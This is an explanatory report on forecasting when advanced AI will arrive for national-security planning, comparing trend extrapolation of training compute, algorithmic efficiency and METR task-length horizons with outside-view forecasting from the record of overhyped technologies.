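# Forecasting Advanced AI for National Security: Capability Trends Versus the Record of Overhyped Technologies

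## Forecasting from trends and forecasting from precedent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters predict when it will arrive in two main ways. Some measure how fast AI and the resources behind it have grown, and extrapolate. Others start from how earlier technologies with similar promise turned out. People who trust the extrapolations tend to predict AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while many doubters expect AGI, or its economic effects, in the 2040s or later.

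In trend extrapolation, forecasters fit a line or an exponential curve to past measurements and read off future values. In AI, they extrapolate the amount of computation used to train systems, test scores, and the length of tasks that systems can finish on their own. To forecast from precedent, they choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases they judge similar to the new one, and find the base rate, which is how often some outcome occurred in that class. If 40 of 100 similar projects collapsed, the base rate of collapse is 40 percent, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next project should start with that estimate.

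### The inside view and the outside view

The argument over the two methods is much older than the current AI boom. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished case data, which describe the particular case, from base-rate data, which describe the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the case data are the author, style and plot, and the base-rate data are the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely on case data even when these are scanty and unreliable, and that this is why plans run late. A building opens on time only if no delivery slips, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, the chance of at least one occurring is about 65 percent.

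Forecasting from the details of the case later became known as the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases as the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied this contrast to decision-making in organisations in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argued that people in organisations make overly optimistic forecasts because they treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios.

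The standard example comes from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*, which describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook for a school course on judgement for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. The members had in effect fitted a crude curve to their own pace, working from the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken, and perhaps adding a few months' margin. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Minutes earlier, Fox's own written estimate had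 been close to everyone else's, but the book took eight more years.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke and does not treat it as proof of the method. He says the first forecast was wrong because the early chapters were easier than the later ones, so the team's early pace did not last, and because nobody could foresee the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic problems that stopped work for long periods.

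A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for doing so. The expert picks a reference class, estimates its average outcome, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and then pulls that estimate toward the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the intuitive estimates and actual outcomes, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect prediction). Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80 percent of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The range of uncertainty is the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so it shrinks much more slowly than one might expect. If ρ were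 0.4 instead, the publisher's range should still be 92 percent as wide as the range for the class. The two psychologists suggested this method to improve practice but had not tested it systematically.

For AGI, both inputs are in dispute. Forecasters disagree about the reference class, and nobody can compute ρ, because there are no arrivals of AGI to compare past forecasts with. A forecaster who thinks the growth curves are highly informative is in effect setting ρ near 1, and one who thinks people have always been bad at such forecasts is setting it near 0.

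Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some questions are "essentially unique", such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, where the expert has only case data to go on. Changing the units sometimes helps, since two unrelated development projects are easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost. They also answered the objection that a forecast pulled toward the average will almost never predict something unprecedented. A fallible forecaster, they replied, can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which in most situations is not worth doing. National security may be an exception, since a planner may accept many false alarms to avoid one bad surprise.

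Outside psychology, the method has been in practical use longest in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford, turned it into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. Forecasters collect finished projects of the same kind, plot how far each overran its budget, place the new project in that distribution and raise its estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than the estimate at the decision to build. Britain made the procedure mandatory for large public projects in 2003, and Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that average overruns fell from 38 percent to 5 percent afterwards. The 38 percent comes from an earlier Treasury study, because the original records no longer existed, and a project with a bigger budget is less likely to exceed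 it. Park's result is good evidence that budgets became more realistic, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone built more cheaply. Critics whom Park cites warn that generous contingencies tend to get spent.

A forecaster can compare a planned railway with hundreds of finished ones, but there are no finished cases of AGI. An AGI forecaster therefore has to choose a reference class from elsewhere, such as earlier AI programmes or other celebrated technologies, and defend the choice.

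It is also not obvious that trend extrapolation always belongs to the inside view. Kahneman's team extrapolated from two chapters of its own book, and he calls that a mistake. An analyst with fifteen years of data on hundreds of AI systems has more to go on, and can also cite the record of similar trends. Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades. On that reading, the analyst also has a reference class, which is past technological trends. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use the two terms so loosely that some writers want to replace them with something less ambiguous. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed this in 2021, four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

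### What the forecast is of

Before comparing two dates it is worth checking that they refer to the same event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, collect the definitions in use. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and RAND's researchers checked it. It is a synthesis of other people's work and adds no data.) The thresholds differ a good deal:

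| Term | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human; in some surveys, outperform humans at every task |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
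| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the main domains of cognition |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals in many domains without a human specifying the methods |
| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Transformative AI | Cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

Sarma and colleagues mainly use AGI to mean human-level performance across a wide range of work, as in the table's first rows. The choice of definition matters because an AI system could pass the economic test without being able to pursue goals of its own, the ability that worries many safety researchers. Even a system that fails every test in the table could be dangerous in cyberattack or biology.

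Sarma and colleagues then sort forecasts by three targets. *Capability* means a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* means people have integrated the ability into widely used products and workflows. *Transformation* means it has begun to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

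In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electrification lagged initial adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help speed its own adoption. But user counts are a weak measure of how much firms have reorganized their work around a tool, and productivity depends on that reorganization.

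Surveys clearly show that forecast dates depend on how the target is defined. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, the median date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they came from the same profession looking at the same evidence. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing effects within a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where thousands of people post probabilities, have to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the forecast date earlier.

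The two methods also tend to forecast different things. Most of the trend curves track capability or inputs to it, while much of the historical record is about deployment and transformation, such as how long factories took to reorganise around electric motors or whether a celebrated weapon changed the outcome of a war. This explains part of the disagreement between forecasters who use trends and those who use precedent, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions after they have agreed on definitions.

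### The two camps

The trend camp claims that progress in AI has been regular enough to project. Training runs have grown steadily for more than a decade, and researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. These patterns have held through several tenfold increases, and the camp sees no principled reason for them to stop at the next one. Several separate measures support the same conclusion. Many in the camp also argue that progress should speed up once AI can do much of the work of AI research, so simply extending the curve may be too cautious. Their forecast doesn't require any one technique to improve forever. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes at length the version put forward by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that each technology flattens out in an S-curve while its successors keep overall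 growth exponential. But extrapolation cannot foresee a break in the curve, and a falling error rate or a rising test score may be a poor measure of general intelligence. Fisher and Severini also describe an awkward precedent. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that the pace of progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

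The precedent camp argues that forecasters should start from the usual fate of technologies that arouse this much excitement, which is delay and a smaller effect than promised. AI has already had booms that ended in funding collapses, known as AI winters. The camp argues that every boom had impressive curves and experts who explained why this time was different, so anyone claiming an exception bears the burden of proof. Flyvbjerg's work suggests a further reason for suspicion. He attributes much of the underestimation of project costs to promoters who shade their forecasts to win approval, and the companies that spend most on AI are often the ones that predict AGI soonest. The analogy is imperfect because the classic evidence on over-optimism concerns people forecasting their own projects, while plenty of AI forecasters work outside the companies or dread the outcome they predict. The camp's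 larger problem is choosing a reference class. Defence megaprojects, general-purpose technologies and past AI booms have different base rates, and the method does not determine which class AGI belongs to. Many members of this camp, especially economists, do not dispute early dates for capability and doubt only that the economy will change quickly.

Fisher and Severini, who call the camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", argue that the dispute is fundamentally philosophical, about how technology and history work, and that technical expertise alone cannot settle it. Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful and name observations that should change people's minds, most importantly whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more improve on tasks unlike anything in their training. Such results could show whether the curves continue. It is harder to test in advance whether the curves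 lead to AGI, and on that question Fisher and Severini have the stronger argument.

Which preparations a security planner should start depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. If the company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the slow work of building expertise and institutions would have to be rushed or would come too late. If AGI is three decades off, a crash programme now would take money and attention from nearer threats. The relevant date is also usually the one for capability, because an AI system that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to an adversary well before it affects productivity statistics, so the slow spread of electricity may be the wrong precedent for security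 planning.

Some people at RAND think planners can prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. In a RAND interview, Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, declined to predict how AI will develop over the next five years. He called AGI plausible and argued that its consequences would be grave enough to justify thinking them through now. Sarma and colleagues compare this to planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Planners who take this approach can use a less precise forecast, but they still need one, because a plan for AGI competes with other plans for staff and money, and planners rank those plans partly by how likely and how near each threat seems.

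## Extrapolating computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters who work from inputs project how much computation developers will use to train an AI system, add the gains from better training methods, and then judge what the resulting system could do. Researchers have measured the growth in computation fairly well but the gains from better methods rather poorly. Nobody has a measurement for the last step, so forecasters have compared future systems with past models, schoolchildren and the human brain.

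### Growth in training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in 2026, the compute behind frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase has been about 10,000×. Forecasters usually convert such rates into orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because these can be added up from year to year. Growth of 5× is 0.7 orders of magnitude.

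Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5× a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who extends the curve is therefore predicting the budgets of a handful of companies, as well as the supply of chips, which is growing more slowly, at about 2.5× a year.

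### What the scaling laws predict

Companies have spent this much largely because error falls so predictably with scale, a pattern that researchers express in formulas called scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues, a group mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, L, followed a power law in compute, C:

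L ∝ C^(−α), with α ≈ 0.05

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. This is an 11 percent cut regardless of the size of the starting run. On logarithmic axes, the results fall on a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

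L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Kaplan's group advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models, but Hoffmann's group found that model size and data should grow in step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that attributes the earlier advice partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments. Its calculations show the two approaches doing about equally well in the range Kaplan tested and diverging at larger scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a calculation that the corrected approach cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the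 largest models of the time. Kaplan's law fitted its data well, but developers who relied on it outside that range wasted compute.

The formula predicts a model's loss but not which jobs it can do. Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, would lower the loss to about 1.86. The probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token would then rise from about 14 percent to about 15.5 percent. A planner cannot tell from the figure of 1.86 whether the larger model could run a procurement office or find a flaw in a power station's software. Researchers had to test trained models to find out that lower loss tends to go with better test scores.

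### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to train better models with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. If a new method matches the old result with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it and uses as much compute as before gets the same effect as tripling the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, and most input-based forecasts extrapolate it.

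The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few long-used collections of English text. They multiplied N and D in Hoffmann's formula by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year, and fitted its growth rate to explain why newer models did better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is about 2.7× a year and is usually rounded to 3×. Their 95 percent interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3× to 1.8× a year.

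At that rate, better methods would have produced a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billionfold. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000× figure because they never saw a gain of 10,000× in their data. Researchers in 2014 did not train language models with enormous amounts of compute, so no model from that year can be compared directly with a recent one.

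Anson Ho also led the work behind the higher figure of about 6×. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by test scores instead of prediction error. Most AI tests soon become too easy to separate a good model from a better one, so the researchers placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F in this way:

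capability = k × log F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is the denominator inside an exponent, small differences in it change this factor a lot. The factor is 5 using k from the first LLaMA family, 4 using the second and 20 using LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, it ranges from 1 to 50.

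Other estimates fall on both sides of these two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices customers pay and found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5× to 10× a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares this with Ho's 8-month halving time and a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price figures concern running models and Ho's concern the computing power needed to train them.

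At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithmic efficiency improves only about 1.6× a year if data and model size stay fixed. The high-end estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. For each capability level, its author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines was 16× a year and a weighted average was 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×.

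With compute growing 5× a year, these rates produce the following totals. The first row has no efficiency gain at all.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude in four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 2.8 |
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 8× | 3.6 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 15× | 4.7 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 30× | 5.9 |
| 10× (Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026) | 50× | 6.8 |
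| 20× (MIRI) | 100× | 8.0 |

Growth of 15× a year would give a developer 4.7 orders of magnitude in four years, a 50,000-fold increase, while growth of 30× a year would give 5.9, an 800,000-fold increase. At the faster rate, the developer would reach 4.7 orders of magnitude in 3.2 years instead of four. Over horizons this short, a forecaster who picks the wrong one of the two best-known estimates is therefore off by less than a year, provided the rest of the method is sound.

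### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024 Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI estimate includes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. It also measures what its author calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Later developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers can't use distillation to surpass the strongest model in the same way, so a catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves.

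The data are also limited. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and some tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Ho concedes that his 2024 paper falsely assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. He cites the critic Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach and colleagues raise a harder problem, because it affects the multiplication itself. They experimented on a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, instead of comparing historical models. They replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all the components together came to under 10×, far below 22,000×.

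The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, did grow. In their experiments it was about 6× in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26× in runs thirty times larger. When they extrapolated to the compute of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's recipe, which both yield larger gains at larger scale. On this reading, much of the efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to time came from the growth of compute.

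If Gundlach and colleagues are right, multiplying 5× compute growth by 3× efficiency gains fairly describes the past, but the two rates are not independent. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should expect efficiency gains to slow with it. Their evidence is limited because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns runs near 10^23. Ho thinks they are partly right, and points out that the past year's capability gains came without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains those gains more easily than scale does.

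The dispute also affects how fast security analysts should expect capabilities to spread. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, matching a model trained today would take 81 times less compute after four years. At 20× a year, it would take 160,000 times less, and many small groups could match today's frontier models. But if most gains appear only at large scale, actors with little compute benefit least, and capabilities should spread more slowly than expected from either rate alone.

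### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known forecast built on this arithmetic is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He estimates that between two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), physical compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and better algorithms added another one or two. He puts each trend at about half an order of magnitude a year.

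He then extends the trends to the end of 2027. He expects two to three more orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total, which would make a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expects gains from what he calls unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model use ability it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, letting it work through a problem in steps, and giving it tools and a longer memory. These changes would turn a chatbot into something more like a remote colleague.

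So far the argument uses quantities that other people have measured, except for unhobbling, for which he gives no firm number. His rates are, if anything, cautious. Half an order of magnitude a year is 3.2×, below Epoch AI's 5× for compute and close to the common 3× for algorithms.

Predicting AGI from these numbers requires judgement. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He reasons that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should take models from high-school to expert level, and he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. After that, he expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

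Nobody can check the school ages assigned to models the way they can check a training run. GPT-4 did well on professional exams but failed at puzzles and errands that a teenager could manage, so no single school age described it. A school grade also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in compute. Even someone who accepts the labels for past models can extrapolate from them only by assuming that the next step up the scale takes as much compute as the last, and that a model that can give an expert's answers could also do the expert's job.

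A better version of this idea uses the combined capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. Capability on that scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by the same factor seems to produce equal gains in test performance. This supports Aschenbrenner's treatment of jumps as comparable in size, but it leaves open what those jumps mean in practice, because the scale's units have no meaning on their own. Ho and colleagues suggest reading them as multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They then ask what tasks a model two such jumps ahead could perform, and admit that intuition is a weak guide.

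### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It then estimates when someone could afford that much computation.

Cotra took about 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computation. A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so a lifetime's learning comes to 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. She estimated the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at roughly 10^41 FLOP. Her other anchors lie between these two, and most assume a neural network about the size of the brain but differ in the length of the tasks it must learn. She weighted the anchors and combined them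 into one probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 methods. She then projected how much compute developers could afford, based on falling chip prices, rising budgets and algorithms that halve the requirement every two to three years. Her forecast is the date when developers can afford the required compute, with a median of around 2050.

The anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. The date is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates because budgets cannot rise forever. Once they level off, progress depends on cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, effective compute takes about four years to grow tenfold, and a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the date by about eight years. Estimates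 of the brain's computation vary by more than a factor of a hundred. Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in the biological figures can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has systematically and independently replicated the model.

Epoch AI lists the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not transform the economy. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and the result doesn't refute the larger anchors, but it shows that matching a brain's lifetime compute is not enough by itself.

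Cotra's *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation, a lower bar than before, and that training on short tasks might suffice. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale. Her assumed rate of algorithmic progress also now looks slow compared with the halving time of about eight months that Ho and colleagues reported in 2024. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that puts updated trends into compute-based models and gets central dates around 2030.

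The forecast moved by two decades in five years because its inputs improved, but a change that large shows it was never precise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in 2021 that the report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also implies that quoting the median alone is misleading.

Judgement also affects models that estimate the compute requirement without biological comparisons, such as Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Epoch AI regards the result as an upper bound, so it rescales the distribution by a factor of 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP to put more probability on lower values. It takes its base rate of algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, from image recognition, and adjusts it with a multiplier because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower.

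### What input trends can show

Compute is among the easier quantities in AI to predict a year or two ahead, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they train models on them. An analyst can use trends in compute to anticipate how large the next models will be and to notice early if companies stop scaling up.

New methods are harder to foresee. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its combined index of test scores has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that extending their capability trend from September 2024 would have produced a forecast that was slightly too low. Nothing in the compute curve indicated that the change was coming. Researchers also lack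 public figures for the compute used in post-training, so the curve now leaves out a growing part of what developers do.

Even telling whether a trend has changed is difficult. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. An analyst who sees an apparent change in a trend would want other evidence before changing a plan.

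Forecasting from inputs also requires that capabilities do not jump while inputs rise smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, adopts the working assumption that general capability will not make large discontinuous leaps so long as compute and research effort increase gradually. It sets no limit on how fast capabilities could advance in calendar time, since AI that does AI research could speed up the growth of the inputs themselves. Under that assumption, developers would see each new level of capability before the next one arrived, but they might have only months to respond.

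## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who extrapolate compute still have to guess what a model trained with a hundred times more of it could do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do without help, measures ability in human working time, a unit planners already use. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which each system fails half the time, which they call its 50 percent time horizon. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the curve to estimate when they will reach a month or a year of human work.

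### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

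Professionals with about five years' experience on average then attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed sessions totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time taken by those who succeeded. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time. Leaving out failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time gave up.

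Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. To turn the successes and failures into a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds and t is the task's length in human time. The researchers estimate h and β for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The value of β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

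The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate. Since σ(1.39) = 0.8, the 80 percent horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). In the 2025 data, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 35 percent of twenty-hour tasks. Its 95 percent horizon would be about 20 minutes on this curve, but METR had too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

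Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days in the 2025 paper, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for machines, so an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon without changing the slope. A tenfold error in the horizons would move a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at that rate.

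A system with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours, and it cannot necessarily do every ten-hour job.

### The series and its doubling time

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
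| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first figure is from the 2025 paper, and the next four are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks. Individual values change when METR revises its methods. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and then at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent.

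The January table gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. Later estimates are between the two faster rates or close to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gave roughly four months.

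The choice of doubling time can move a forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would require a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, that takes 11 months and ends in January 2027. If it doubles every four months, it takes 15 months, and if it doubles every 196 days, it takes about 25 months and ends in early 2028. Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a very similar event as a trigger for planners. They write that if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, the assumptions behind longer timelines need revision.

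No statistical rule determines the right window. The long series averages over changes in how developers build models, including the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, while the recent one rests on few models, so a single jump could look like a lasting rate. So far the faster rates have predicted later results better. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to 167 hours and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached about five hours by February 2026. METR measured about twelve hours, though on the revised tasks. The rate could fall again, for instance if growth in compute slows.

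Requiring higher reliability adds a further delay. If the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. That is a delay of seven months if horizons double every 89 days, or 15 months if they double every 196 days. In the 2025 paper, the two horizons had nearly the same doubling time, 204 and 207 days. Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit that pattern. The Decoder reports its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes, which is about the same as older models' and one-eleventh of its 50 percent horizon.

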